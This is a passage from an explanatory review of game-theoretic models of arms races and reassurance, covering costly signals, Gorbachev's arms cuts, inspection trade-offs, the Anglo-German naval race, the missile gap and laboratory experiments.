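| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

More mistrustful states need smaller gestures, as Kydd says, but once mistrust exceeds 0.5 no size works, because an aggressor in this example gains twice as much by fooling its rival as a peaceful state gains from peace. Yoder and Haynes present Kydd's model with payoffs that make the two gains equal, so some size of gesture always works. In his 2000 article, Kydd states more carefully that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Whether that holds depends on how much an aggressor could win by deceit, and a frightened government may well think the answer is a great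 deal.

Misperception narrows the range further. If each state has a 5% chance of mistaking the other's restraint for arming, a peaceful state will risk a gesture only up to about 1.0, because the gesture may be wasted and may leave it exposed in the second round as well. The smallest gesture that an aggressor won't copy also falls, but by less, to about 0.81. If the chance of error is above about 11%, no gesture works at a mistrust of 0.4.

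Even where a suitable gesture exists, states may not use it. Arming in both rounds is also an equilibrium, though Kydd sets it aside as unrealistic. When Yoder and Haynes had students play the game for money, medium-sized gestures did work best, but pairs of peaceful players still failed to reach peace much more often than the model predicts.

### Four ways to make a signal costly

The gesture in Kydd's game is a round of restraint. In practice, a state can make a signal costly in several ways. Fearon described two of them in 1997, and Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) added two more. Quek sorts the four by when the state incurs the cost and whether the final cost depends on what the state does afterwards.

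| | Cost is the same whatever the state does later | Cost depends on what the state does later |
|---|---|---|
| State pays now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| State pays later | Instalment costs | Tying hands |

Most of the research concerns signals of resolve, which show that a state is willing to fight. For example, the United States might build a nuclear base in another country to show that it will defend that country. The construction cost is a sunk cost, because the United States cannot recover it whether or not it fights. The running cost, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year for one NATO base, is an instalment cost, because the United States has committed itself to paying it in future.

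A state ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a loss only if it breaks its word. Fearon's example is President Clinton's mobilisation of troops against Haiti, after which backing down would have embarrassed him in front of voters and other governments.

A reducible cost is one that a state bears now but can partly offset by doing what it said it would. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. The evacuation would have been a waste if he had been bluffing, but in a war it would have saved lives, so carrying out his threat would have done less harm to Americans.

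These are pure types, and Quek stresses that most real signals combine several. The mobilisation against Haiti, for example, also cost money that Clinton could not get back.

A state can also use the four kinds of costly signal to show restraint. It can destroy missiles (a sunk cost) or host foreign inspectors for years (an instalment cost). It can convert an arms factory to civilian production, which benefits the state only if it turns out not to need the weapons (a reducible cost). It can also sign a treaty that would bring blame on it if it cheated (tying its hands). No court can enforce such a treaty, so it constrains a government only as much as the blame would hurt.

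### Why restraint is harder to prove than resolve

The difference between the two kinds of signal is clearest with sunk costs. Suppose a state in the reassurance game could burn money in public instead of holding back. A peaceful state would pay up to 0.6 to be trusted, but an aggressor would pay up to 1.2, so it would match any sum a peaceful state was willing to burn. In a dispute over territory, by contrast, the state that cares most about the territory usually gains most from being believed, so it can outspend a bluffer.

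So spending that hurts both types equally can prove resolve, but not peaceful aims in this game. Restraint can prove peaceful aims because an aggressor loses more from it than a peaceful state does (1.4w against 0.5w). Destroying missiles is informative mainly because an aggressor would have wanted to use them, and only slightly because they are expensive.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives three further reasons why restraint is harder to signal than resolve. One is that honest signals of resolve can require almost no sacrifice. A government that already intends to defend an ally loses nothing by committing itself to do so. But a peaceful government that cuts its army is more exposed until its rival responds. Some peaceful governments will therefore refuse to cut, and an aggressor that also refuses will not stand out.

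A rising state may show restraint only because it is still too weak to do otherwise, so its rival learns little about how it will behave once it is strong. But its threats become more believable as it grows, since it will be more willing to fight later.

Finally, the rival may not know which of the state's aims the restraint concerns. A state in a dispute wants to make clear what it cares about so that it gets concessions on the right issue. An aggressor has an incentive to hide what it cares about, because it can then give way on something it hardly values and present this as evidence that its aims in general are peaceful.

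Yoder claims only that these obstacles make reassurance harder. In the 1980s, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made the best-known attempt to overcome them, which Kydd uses to illustrate his theory.

### Gorbachev's concessions

Gorbachev's early gestures required little sacrifice. In August 1985, five months after taking office, he halted Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. He gave up nothing by making the proposal, and the halt was easy to reverse, as the Soviet Union showed when it resumed testing in February 1987.

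Gorbachev made a greater sacrifice in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which he and President Reagan signed in December 1987. It banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States 846. The Soviet total included the Oka, or SS-23, which Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, count among the Soviet military's most advanced systems.

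Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan in 1988. On 7 December that year, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth of the total, without asking for anything in return. It would also remove 10,000 tanks from Europe and withdraw six tank divisions, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire, from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary.

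These cuts were close to an ideal signal because they would hurt an aggressor much more than a security seeker. A Soviet Union that hoped to overrun Western Europe needed the tanks and the river-crossing units, while one that wanted only to be safe could spare them, since its nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion.

Some of Gorbachev's most striking reforms were domestic, such as releasing dissidents and relaxing the limits on Jewish emigration. These reforms did not make the Soviet Union more vulnerable to foreign attack, so even a very mistrustful government could have made them. The West could infer something about Soviet foreign policy from them only to the extent that governments which repress less at home also have more limited aims abroad.

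William Wohlforth and other realists explain the concessions mainly by Soviet decline. The economy had stagnated for years while the armed forces took a very large share of it, and the price of oil, a major Soviet export, collapsed in 1986. In their view, Gorbachev cut the armed forces because he could no longer afford them, and any effect on Western opinion was a side benefit.

If Gorbachev cut Soviet forces to save money, the cuts should have fallen on whatever cost most, whether or not it frightened anyone, and Moscow should have rearmed once it had the money. If he wanted to reassure the West, he should have cut the forces that threatened it most and made the cuts easy to check. Western leaders should also have changed their minds more when he gave up a lot than when he gave up little. Kydd thinks they did, and that Gorbachev made progress only with moves that sacrificed as much as the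 withdrawals from Afghanistan and Eastern Europe.

The record gives some support to each reading. Leaving Afghanistan and discharging half a million people saved the Soviet Union money, as the economic reading predicts, but destroying missiles it had already paid for saved little. Documents on the INF talks published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that most of the proposals for even stricter inspections and deeper cuts came from the Soviet side. A government interested only in savings had no need to offer inspections, although it might have accepted them to get a deal.

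A third explanation is that Gorbachev himself had become less mistrustful. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, argues that the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of growing trust. Wheeler, Baker and Considine, in *Trust or verification?*, argue that Gorbachev accepted strict inspection under the INF treaty because he had come to trust Reagan. This would explain why he took the risk, but American officials still had to judge whether an aggressive Soviet leader might have done the same.

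Bayes' rule shows how much that judgment mattered. Suppose American mistrust was 0.4 before the December 1988 announcement, and every peaceful Soviet government would have made the cuts. If one in ten aggressive governments would also have made them to save money, mistrust should have fallen to about 0.06. If half of aggressive governments would have done so, mistrust should have fallen only to 0.25, still above the threshold.

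Some American officials feared that Gorbachev wanted a breathing space in which to rebuild Soviet strength. The reassurance game can represent this if we suppose that economic trouble makes arming in the first round more expensive for the Soviet Union by 0.3w, whatever its type, but that it expects to recover by the second. An aggressor now loses 1.1w by copying a gesture, instead of 1.4w, so the gesture has to be at least 1.09 to deter it. A gesture of 1 would have proved peaceful aims in better times, but is now too small. A peaceful Soviet government is willing to make the larger gesture because arming has become less attractive to it too.

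So a poor state can still reassure its rival, but its gestures have to be bigger. Poverty may also be why its government wants to reassure the rival, and Kydd's theory does not try to explain where a state's aims come from. Even a convincing gesture shows only what the present government wants. Patell and Guest (2026) emphasise this weakness in *Demonstrating Restraint* when they apply these signals to AI.

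Gorbachev's decision in 1989 to let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall without sending in troops was harder to explain as a bid for breathing space. If he had planned to resume the contest later, he would have been giving up the territory from which any attack on Western Europe would have to start, and he could not have expected to get it back without a war.

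## Arms races driven by something other than mistrust

Costly restraint can calm a rival only if the rival is arming because it doubts a state's aims. Some arms races would continue even if both governments knew each other's intentions, and gestures like Gorbachev's would not stop them. Jervis argued in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that if the main aim of arms control is to make war less likely, any theory of it has to rest on a theory of what causes war. Efforts to end arms races likewise have to rest on an account of what drives them, because a policy that ends one kind can prolong another.

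### Two states that would both cheat

Reassurance does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, but repeated play can if each state is able to see what the other does.

In the first table, mutual restraint is worth 1 and arming alone is worth 1.5. Suppose two states agree to hold back every year, and that if either catches the other cheating, both arm from then on and get 0. Compared with keeping the agreement, a state that cheats gains 0.5 a year until it is caught, then loses 1 a year for good. If a state values next year at 90% of this year, it will keep the agreement as long as cheating carries at least a 6% chance of discovery each year. Mistrust, q, does not appear in this calculation because both sides already know that the other would cheat if it could get away with it. The remedy for this kind of arms race is monitoring, backed by a credible threat to respond.

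Fearon objects that this reasoning holds only if the victim survives to retaliate. If the cheating state can use its lead to conquer the other, a threat to resume the race next year will not deter it.

### Arming with nothing to hide

In Fearon's main model, the states build arms and attack as in his version with hidden aims, but each knows that the other would take its territory if it could do so with little loss. A state wins if it has at least m times as many arms as its rival.

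Suppose a state can win once it has m times as many units as its rival, and m is 1.5. If each state has two units, one that builds a third while its rival does not reaches that ratio and can win. If each has three, building a fourth gives a ratio of only 1.33, which is not enough. Both states therefore build three units and stop. In general, they stop at the smallest whole number of units above 1/(m − 1), provided that conquest is worth the cost of a unit and the race is not too expensive to finish.

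| Ratio needed to win (m) | Units each state builds |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 11 |

Talks cannot produce a lower level than this, because at any lower level one side would gain by building once more and attacking. Talks can sometimes help states come down from a higher level. In a version where more arms improve the odds of victory without guaranteeing it, a state with four units may have reason to attack a state with three, even though three against three is stable. Neither state can then safely cut from four to three alone, but they can safely do it together.

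A unit in this model is whatever a state can build before its rival notices. Faster detection makes each unit smaller and lowers the level of arms at which the race stops. When states' aims were hidden, faster detection had the opposite effect on security seekers, so the effect of better monitoring depends on why states are arming.

Arms can also benefit a state without a war. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) models states whose weapons also help them get their way on disputed issues. As a much simpler illustration, suppose two states divide something worth 100 in proportion to what they spend on arms. Each does best to spend 25 if the other does the same. They split the prize equally and are left with 25 each, when they could have had 50 each if neither had armed. If they agreed to spend only 12.5 each, they would be left with 37.5, but either could then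 gain about 4 more by secretly raising its spending to about 23.

Fearon finds that states can limit this competition, but the danger of war restricts how much. Reducing the value of what they are competing for would also lower their spending. If the prize in the illustration were worth 40, each state would spend 10.

### Testing whether a rival can keep up

A state can be unsure of a rival's strength rather than its aims. In *Arms Races and Arms Control* (2000), Kydd modelled the view, common among hawks, that an arms race is a contest of endurance. In the model, two states dispute a territory that they can divide in any proportion, and one state does not know whether the other, the challenger, is rich or poor.

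1. The challenger demands a larger share, and the other state accepts or refuses.
2. The challenger chooses how much to spend on arms, and then the other state does.
3. The challenger makes a second offer.
4. Either state can attack.

A rich challenger can afford to arm until the other state gives way. A poor one cannot, but it may make the same demand and hope to be taken for rich. Suppose the other state loses 20 if it concedes at once. If it refuses, it loses 30 against a rich challenger, because it pays for more weapons and then concedes anyway, and it loses nothing against a poor one. It should then refuse if it thinks the chance that the challenger is rich is below two-thirds. If it refuses and the challenger is in fact rich, an arms race follows.

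The race never leads to war in this model, because spending reveals the challenger's strength before anyone has to decide whether to attack. Kydd concludes that arms races need not make war more likely and may make it less likely. In *Arms Races and the Onset of War* (2018), a student thesis that reviews such models, Arlt goes further and argues that the race itself brings about peace by giving the states the information they need to settle. Both conclusions depend on the race revealing strength rather than raising doubts about aims, as it does in Kydd's earlier model of the spiral.

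Kydd also finds that arms control is hardest to achieve when states need it most. A challenger that wants to prove its strength has no interest in a limit on spending, and a state that suspects a bluff wants to see whether its rival can pay for an arms race. Showing restraint to reassure a challenger would be a mistake here, because the challenger could take it as a sign that the other side is short of money.

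### Promises that a stronger state would break

Even full information about aims and strength does not guarantee peace. In 1995 Fearon asked why states fight, given that war is costly and they could agree in advance on a division that both prefer to fighting. As Arlt summarises his answer, states may have private information that they want to misrepresent, be unable to commit to a deal, or be disputing something they cannot divide. The commitment problem is worst when power is shifting.

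Suppose A holds a territory worth 1 a year, and both states value each year at 90% of the one before, so the territory is worth 10 in total. A war would reduce each side's payoff by 1. A has a 0.8 probability of winning a war today, but B is growing quickly, and from next year that probability will be 0.4.

- If A fights now, it expects 0.8 × 10 − 1, or 7.
- If A waits, it can have at most 1 this year. Next year B can hold it to what it would get from a war, which is 0.4 × 10 − 1, or 3. That is worth 2.7 today, so waiting is worth at most 3.7.

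B would get only 1 from a war now, so it would gladly promise A three-quarters of the territory for ever, worth 7.5 to A and leaving 2.5 for B. But B could get 5 by fighting next year, so it would break the promise then, and because both states know this, A attacks now.

Robert Powell argued in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power cause many wars of this kind. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.77 next year, waiting would be worth at least 7.03 and A would have no reason to attack. A might also start an arms race to stop the shift instead of attacking. The two states in Fearon's 2011 model can face a related problem. In one example, they fight at the start because a stable level would require six units of arms each, and neither can promise not to exploit a lower level.

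B is hiding nothing in this example, so proving what it wants today would not solve the problem. B would have to slow its own growth in power or accept an arrangement that would still restrain it once it was strong.

Offensive realists make a related objection to reassurance in general. A government's intentions today do not show what it or its successors will want later, so even a state that has proved it is peaceful remains a danger.

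The reply is that a state can hold back without being certain its rival will stay peaceful, as long as the chance that the rival is aggressive stays below the state's threshold for arming. Suppose a rival is certainly peaceful today and has a 2% chance each year of turning aggressive. The chance that it is aggressive is about 10% after five years and passes a threshold of 20% only in the twelfth. A state that would need five years to rebuild its forces can therefore hold back for now and watch for a change.

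This reply is weaker when a mistake would do more harm. If l were 20 instead of 2, the threshold would be about 0.024, and the same 2% risk would exceed it in the second year. The objection is therefore strongest for weapons that might settle a contest before the loser could respond, and weak for tanks.

### Why inspectors are unwelcome

Most of these problems would be easier if states could verify each other's restraint. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom arrange this, even though the world spent about 2.2% of its total output on armed forces in 2016. They argue that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, cannot by itself account for the lack of agreements, because a state can show that it is complying by letting inspectors in.

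In their model, one state might arm and the other monitors it, though the results also hold when both can arm. They find that if inspection had no military side effects, the two states would always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. Suppose one state can arm fast and the other responds slowly. With perfect monitoring, the slow state would discover a violation at once and respond at the same speed as it would have without a deal. It therefore loses nothing by agreeing, and both sides save money until one cheats.

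Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, makes a popular argument against arms control when he criticises Americans for assuming that their opponents share their goals. Coe and Vaynman's model is a good answer to this argument. The two sides' goals in the model are directly opposed, but they can still reach a deal because neither wants to pay for an arms race. Coe and Vaynman reply to Fearon that he lets a state finish a round of building before its rival can react, which amounts to assuming that monitoring is imperfect.

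Inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying with an agreement. A visit to check that a base holds no banned missiles can also show how to attack the base. An agreement therefore works only if inspections reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to exploit what it has learned. Suppose deterring cheating takes a 60% chance of detection, but inspections thorough enough to give more than a 40% chance expose the inspected state to attack. In that case, no agreement will work.

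Coe and Vaynman test this against cases that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

| Arms to be limited | Could states check without inspectors? | Risk from inspection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes, through spies and the press | None needed | Agreement |
| Land and air forces, same period | No, civilian factories and conscripts looked much the same | Severe | No agreement |
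| Iraq's banned weapons, 1991–2003 | No | Severe | No lasting agreement |
| Missiles under SALT I, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | None needed | Agreement |
| Medium-range missiles, 1980–83 | No, the launchers were mobile | Severe | No agreement |
| Medium-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Mild, after a redesign | INF Treaty |

Britain resisted inspection between the wars because it had too few weapons. Its First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which would have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised it could not accept them itself. The negotiators settled on narrower access, with a sensor at one Soviet factory that could detect a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

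Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of guilt. The office that had hidden the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

Bayes' rule shows how much that inference depended on the risk inspections posed to a regime without banned weapons. Suppose officials began with a 50% belief that Iraq had such weapons, and that 90% of regimes with them would obstruct inspectors. If only 10% of regimes without them would do so, obstruction should raise the belief to 90%. If 60% of regimes without them would obstruct because they feared a coup, it should raise the belief only to 60%.

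The trade-off partly involves mistrust, because the risk of opening a base depends in part on what the inspecting side wants. Saddam's fears were justified, but the Soviet case is less clear. Coe and Vaynman write that Soviet leaders accepted inspections after concluding that their generals were protecting waste and incompetence more than military secrets. Gorbachev's growing trust in Reagan would also explain the decision, and both accounts predict the same treaty.

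Perkovich, in *No Losers*, blames the recent collapse of nuclear arms control on domestic politics that punish compromise, new technologies and contests among more than two powers. Coe and Vaynman think domestic opposition matters mainly because governments refuse the intrusive inspections that would satisfy hawks on the other side. Their theory suggests that better satellites, more open societies and inspectors from a third party that both sides trust should make arms control easier, and that weapons resembling civilian technology should be harder to limit. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, consider the same trade-off between reassuring a rival and accepting intrusive inspections for advanced AI.

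### Telling the causes apart

Any of these causes can make two arsenals grow together, so spending figures alone are not enough to tell which one is at work. The causes differ in what should speed up a state's arming and in how the state should respond if its rival provably holds back.

| Why a state arms | What should speed it up | If the rival provably holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Mistrust | Signs of hostile aims | It holds back too |
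| Temptation to cheat | Gaps in monitoring | It arms if it expects to escape discovery |
| Concessions | A more valuable dispute | It arms and asks for more |
| A test of strength | Doubt about what the rival can afford | It may see weakness and press its demands |
| A shift in power | Forecasts of the rival's growth | It keeps arming unless the restraint will last |

The most useful evidence is what a state does when it could arm unobserved, because under close monitoring a state that would like to cheat behaves much like a peaceful one. Iraq stopped its weapons programmes but planned to restart them once sanctions ended, which suggests that pressure was restraining it.

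The relative size of two states' arsenals is poor evidence of their aims. Fearon also studies a race between a security seeker and a greedy state, in which each knows what the other wants. The security seeker is likely to arm more because it needs to deter an attack, while the greedy state has no use for weapons that its rival will match. In all five of his numerical examples, there is at least a 97% chance that only the security seeker is armed when the race ends.

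Whether a race ends in war is not a much better guide. *Arms Races and the Opportunity for Peace* (1988) uses a model of sequential decisions to show that arms races are neither necessary nor sufficient for war, and that the absence of a race can sometimes set off violence.

In a correction to his 2018 article, Fearon predicts more specifically that when one state comes to value territory more, the other's level of arms tends to rise. Mistrust would often have the same effect, since a state that values territory more is also more likely to be aggressive. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need a case where a state already knew its rival's aims well and only the value of the territory changed.

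Government archives can help show whether mistrust is the motive, because officials sometimes write down what they would do if they trusted the other side. A minister who would keep building even with that trust is not arming out of mistrust. But some records, such as Nicholson's memorandum on the Persian railway, do not mention mutual restraint at all.

Real races also tend to have several causes at once. Western governments cut their forces after the Soviet withdrawals from Eastern Europe, as we would expect if they had been arming out of mistrust. But the Soviet Union was also becoming much weaker, which would have given those governments a reason to cut even if Soviet aims had never worried them.

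## What history and experiments show about misread intentions

Archives and memoirs sometimes show what each side in an arms race believed about the other. Two standard examples of costly misjudgment are the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 and the American missile programme that followed fears of a "missile gap" between 1957 and 1961. In both, one government badly overestimated what the other was building. It is less clear whether it also misjudged the other's intentions.

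### The Anglo-German naval race

Germany began to build a large battle fleet under navy laws of 1898 and 1900, and Britain responded by building more ships. From 1906 the two countries competed mainly in dreadnoughts, a new kind of battleship so powerful that it made older ones nearly obsolete.

Baliga and Sjöström cite Sontag (1933) and Wainstein (1971) for the common view that mutual distrust caused this race, not any country's desire for war. Officials on both sides were certainly distrustful. In January 1907 Eyre Crowe, an official at the British Foreign Office, considered two explanations of German conduct. Germany might be trying to dominate Europe and the seas, or it might be a growing country that wanted more influence and had no fixed plan. Crowe thought Britain did not need to decide between them, because a Germany of the second kind would be just as dangerous once it was strong.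 In the notation of the models, he did not know q but thought l was enormous, so even a small doubt justified building. German officials feared that the Royal Navy would sink their fleet in harbour before it was ready. The fear had some basis, since Britain's First Sea Lord, John Fisher, had suggested something of the kind to the King.

Other German documents fit a different explanation. In June 1897 Alfred von Tirpitz, who was taking charge of the German navy office, told the Kaiser in a secret memorandum that Britain was Germany's most dangerous enemy at sea and that Germany needed a fleet as a source of political power against it. The fleet had to be strong enough that Britain would sooner make concessions than fight a battle that would leave it weak against other navies even if Britain won.

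Some historians doubt that mistrust was the main cause of the Anglo-German naval race. In his 1971 study of Tirpitz's plan, Volker Berghahn argued that it was directed against Britain from the start and was also meant to strengthen the monarchy against its opponents at home. Paul Kennedy, in *The Rise of the Anglo-German Antagonism* (1980), emphasised Germany's rapid economic growth and its desire to change an international order that Britain wanted to keep. If they are right, the race was mostly about concessions and shifting power, and British reassurance would not have stopped it.

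The clearest mistake came in 1909, when the Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly building ships faster than its published programme allowed. It had learned that Germany was placing some contracts early.

| Dreadnoughts, including battlecruisers | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 1912, as the Admiralty feared in 1909 | – | 17 to 21 |
| Spring 1912, actual | 15 | 9 |
| August 1914, actual | 29 | 17 |

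Britain ordered eight dreadnoughts that year, though the cabinet had been arguing over whether to order four or six. Churchill, who had wanted only four, later wrote that there had been no secret German dreadnoughts. The Admiralty's error was about Germany's actions and resembles e in the models, except that Germany was in fact arming and Britain was wrong only about the pace.

In March 1912 Churchill, then in charge of the Admiralty, proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year. If Germany did not build the three large ships it had planned, Britain would not build the five it would otherwise need. The Kaiser replied that such arrangements were possible only between allies. The arms race was already more than ten years old, although Baliga and Sjöström say that the Kaiser's hawkish answer triggered it.

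The proposal was also a poor test of what either side wanted. A holiday would have saved both countries money and left Britain comfortably ahead, so Britain would have been happy to suggest it whether it wanted only safety or was determined to rule the seas. Germany's refusal is nearly as hard to interpret. A month earlier the British war minister, Lord Haldane, had gone to Berlin to discuss slowing the race, and the Germans had asked for a promise of British neutrality in a European war in return. Germany would have wanted that promise whether it planned to attack France or was afraid of France and Russia.

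The Anglo-German naval race slowed from about 1912, when Germany gave priority to its army, although neither government had yet reassured the other about its aims. If mistrust of Britain had been the main reason for the German naval programme, the programme would probably not have slowed while that mistrust remained.

### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962.

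The expected Soviet missile force did not appear. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, draws on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at RAND. Ellsberg wrote that the 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at exactly four ICBMs, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. He seems to have misremembered the estimate slightly, since the declassified version from September 1961 gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, but the real number was probably close to four.

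| | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| Estimate of August 1958, for 1960 | 100 |
| Estimate of August 1958, for 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| Estimate of September 1961, for that month | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Ellsberg's figure for 1961 | 4 |

This was an error about capabilities, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged it. He boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. According to his son Sergei, he knew this was untrue and thought all that mattered was that the Americans believed it. In the models of reassurance, a state that holds back wants its rival to notice its restraint. Khrushchev wanted the Americans to overestimate his missile force so that he could win concessions over Berlin and elsewhere. That makes him more like the poor challenger in Kydd's model of arms races as tests of strength than like a frightened security seeker.

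The Bulletin mentions that the US Army and Navy dissented at the time, but that officials sidelined their opinions. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new missiles, tended to give the highest estimates.

How much the discovery should have changed Washington's view of Soviet aims depends on why there were so few missiles. Suppose Washington had seen a 50% chance that the Soviet government was aggressive, and that 80% of aggressive Soviet governments would have built a large force by 1961, compared with 20% of peaceful ones. Finding a small force should have reduced that estimate to 20%. But the first Soviet ICBM was slow to fuel and easy to destroy on the ground, so an aggressive government might have preferred to wait for a better one. If only 40% of aggressive governments would have built the large force, the estimate should have fallen only to about 43%.

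Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, yet the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Desmond Ball argues in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) that this number largely reflected what the Kennedy administration could get the Air Force and Congress to accept. Fear of a Soviet lead helped start the programme, but it cannot explain how large the programme became.

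The Bulletin adds an earlier case in which the Americans were right about their rival's aims but wrong about its actions. Many of the scientists who called for an American atomic bomb feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a crash programme, because it expected the work to take three or four years and needed the resources elsewhere. The Bulletin still argues that the scientists were right to press ahead in 1942, given how little they knew. So a race can be based on a mistake even when nobody has reasoned badly, as in the spirals in Kydd's model.

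These cases are too few and unrepresentative to show whether Kydd is right that tragic spirals are rare. Historians write much more about races that were very expensive or came before a war than about alarms that passed without anyone building anything. The documents are also selective, because officials often write memoranda to win an argument. Crowe wanted Britain to stand firm against Germany, so his paper is better evidence of what he thought would persuade his colleagues than of how much the cabinet feared Germany.

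### What politicians believed about their rivals

In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, the psychologist Scott Plous (1985) used surveys to ask US senators and a group of people standing in for Soviet leaders directly about intentions. He also examined the two governments' public statements, and concluded that the nuclear arms race might not be a prisoner's dilemma.

Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, calls the alternative a perceptual dilemma. Each side prefers mutual arms reductions above all and ranks disarming while the other arms as the worst outcome, but believes the other would most like to be the only one armed. In the terms used here, both states are peaceful types in a stag hunt, but each mistakes the other for an aggressive type, so mistrust is close to 1 when it should be 0.

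The Russian-speaking psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner had described a similar idea earlier. After visiting the Soviet Union, he reported in 1961 that the Russians' distorted picture of Americans was "curiously similar to our view of them", as Abbe (2026) recalls in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for the US Army War College. Plous put this impression in a form that a survey could test.

His evidence is weaker for the first half of the claim than for the second. A senator who says that the Soviet Union wants to be the only one armed is probably reporting a real belief, but almost any politician would say that the United States prefers mutual reductions, whatever the country would do if it had the chance to get ahead. This problem is worse for public declarations and for people standing in for Soviet leaders.

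For the 1993 article, Plous asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what American and Soviet leaders wanted. Foreign legislators have less reason to flatter either superpower, but they had no special knowledge of its leaders' private aims. Plous limits the claim to the later part of the Cold War and accepts that the two sides' preferences resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the conflict.

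Even accurate survey answers would not show whether leaders reasoned badly. A state that is wrong about one rival may still have judged the odds correctly, just as a householder who insures against a fire that never comes has not made a mistake. To demonstrate bias, Plous would need to show that leaders overestimate hostility across many rivals. His proposed remedy does not depend on proving such bias. He recommends a clear series of disarmament steps with a time limit, which resembles what Gorbachev had done a few years earlier.

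### Arms races in the laboratory

In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets the payoffs and so has a much better idea than a historian of what each player stands to gain. Researchers have used such games for decades. In *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, Pilisuk (1984) used a modified prisoner's dilemma in which players could launch a surprise attack or ask to inspect each other's weapons.

In *Arms Races and Conflict* (working paper 2019, journal version 2021), Abbink, Dong and Huang paired 228 students at Monash University in Australia for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned money from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for A$1. A player could also pay A$1.50 to strike. A strike by the player with more rockets destroyed the other's past earnings and 90% of the value of their later ones. If the two had equal numbers of rockets, both players suffered these losses.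 The instructions used neutral words, such as "token" for a rocket.

Most players armed, even though nobody could make money by striking. Players who cared only about money, and knew that their partners did too, would never have struck and so would never have needed rockets.

| Version of the game | Pairs | Pairs with a strike | Average spending on rockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start equal and see each other's rockets | 29 | 45% | A$7.22 |
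| Both start equal, rockets hidden | 29 | 10% | A$7.60 |
| One starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 70% | A$2.43 |
| One starts half a rocket ahead, and the two can trade | 26 | 27% | A$3.27 |

In the first version, one player got ahead in 17 pairs. The leader struck at once in nine of them and later in four more. When rockets were hidden, one player got ahead in 16 pairs, but nobody in those pairs struck. Players armed about as much as in the first version, but they did not dare to attack when they could not see whether they were ahead. This gives some support to Khrushchev's instinct to hide his weakness. It also suggests that inspections can be dangerous when they reveal which side is weaker, as Coe and Vaynman argue.

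Abbink and colleagues attribute the arming mainly to fear. Most of the evidence fits, but three players in the first version paid to strike in the last round, when they no longer had any attack to fear. That looks like spite. So the game contained some aggressive players, even though the payoffs gave nobody a reason to be aggressive. The other players may have guessed this, in which case their fear was not a misreading.

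Yoder and Haynes had more control over this problem in their test of Kydd's reassurance game because they assigned each player peaceful or aggressive payoffs. They also told everyone the chance that a partner was aggressive, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. Their 321 subjects, nearly all undergraduates, played many short games with changing partners. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right.

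On the standard payoff scale, g and l were both 0.5, which gives a threshold of 0.50. For 14 of the 18 versions, Kydd's model predicts that peaceful pairs will always reach peace by the second round. Yoder and Haynes chose versions that favoured cooperation so that a failure would count against the theory. When the chance of an aggressive partner was two-thirds, peaceful pairs ended up in conflict 60% to 80% of the time, even with medium-sized gestures.

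The players partly understood the signals. With the smallest stakes, fewer than 60% of the players who held back in the first round were peaceful, compared with nearly 85% with the largest stakes. Players' trust in a partner who had held back also rose with the stakes, but they remained unsure even after the most convincing gestures. At a mistrust of about 15%, far below the threshold, a peaceful player who expected peaceful partners to hold back should have held back too.

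An earlier study, *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek, 2016), found a similar gap with signals of resolve. In its three experiments, players with a strong reason to fight were more likely to spend money to prove it, but the players they were trying to impress did not back down as expected. So a state may send the signal the theory recommends and still fail to get its message across.

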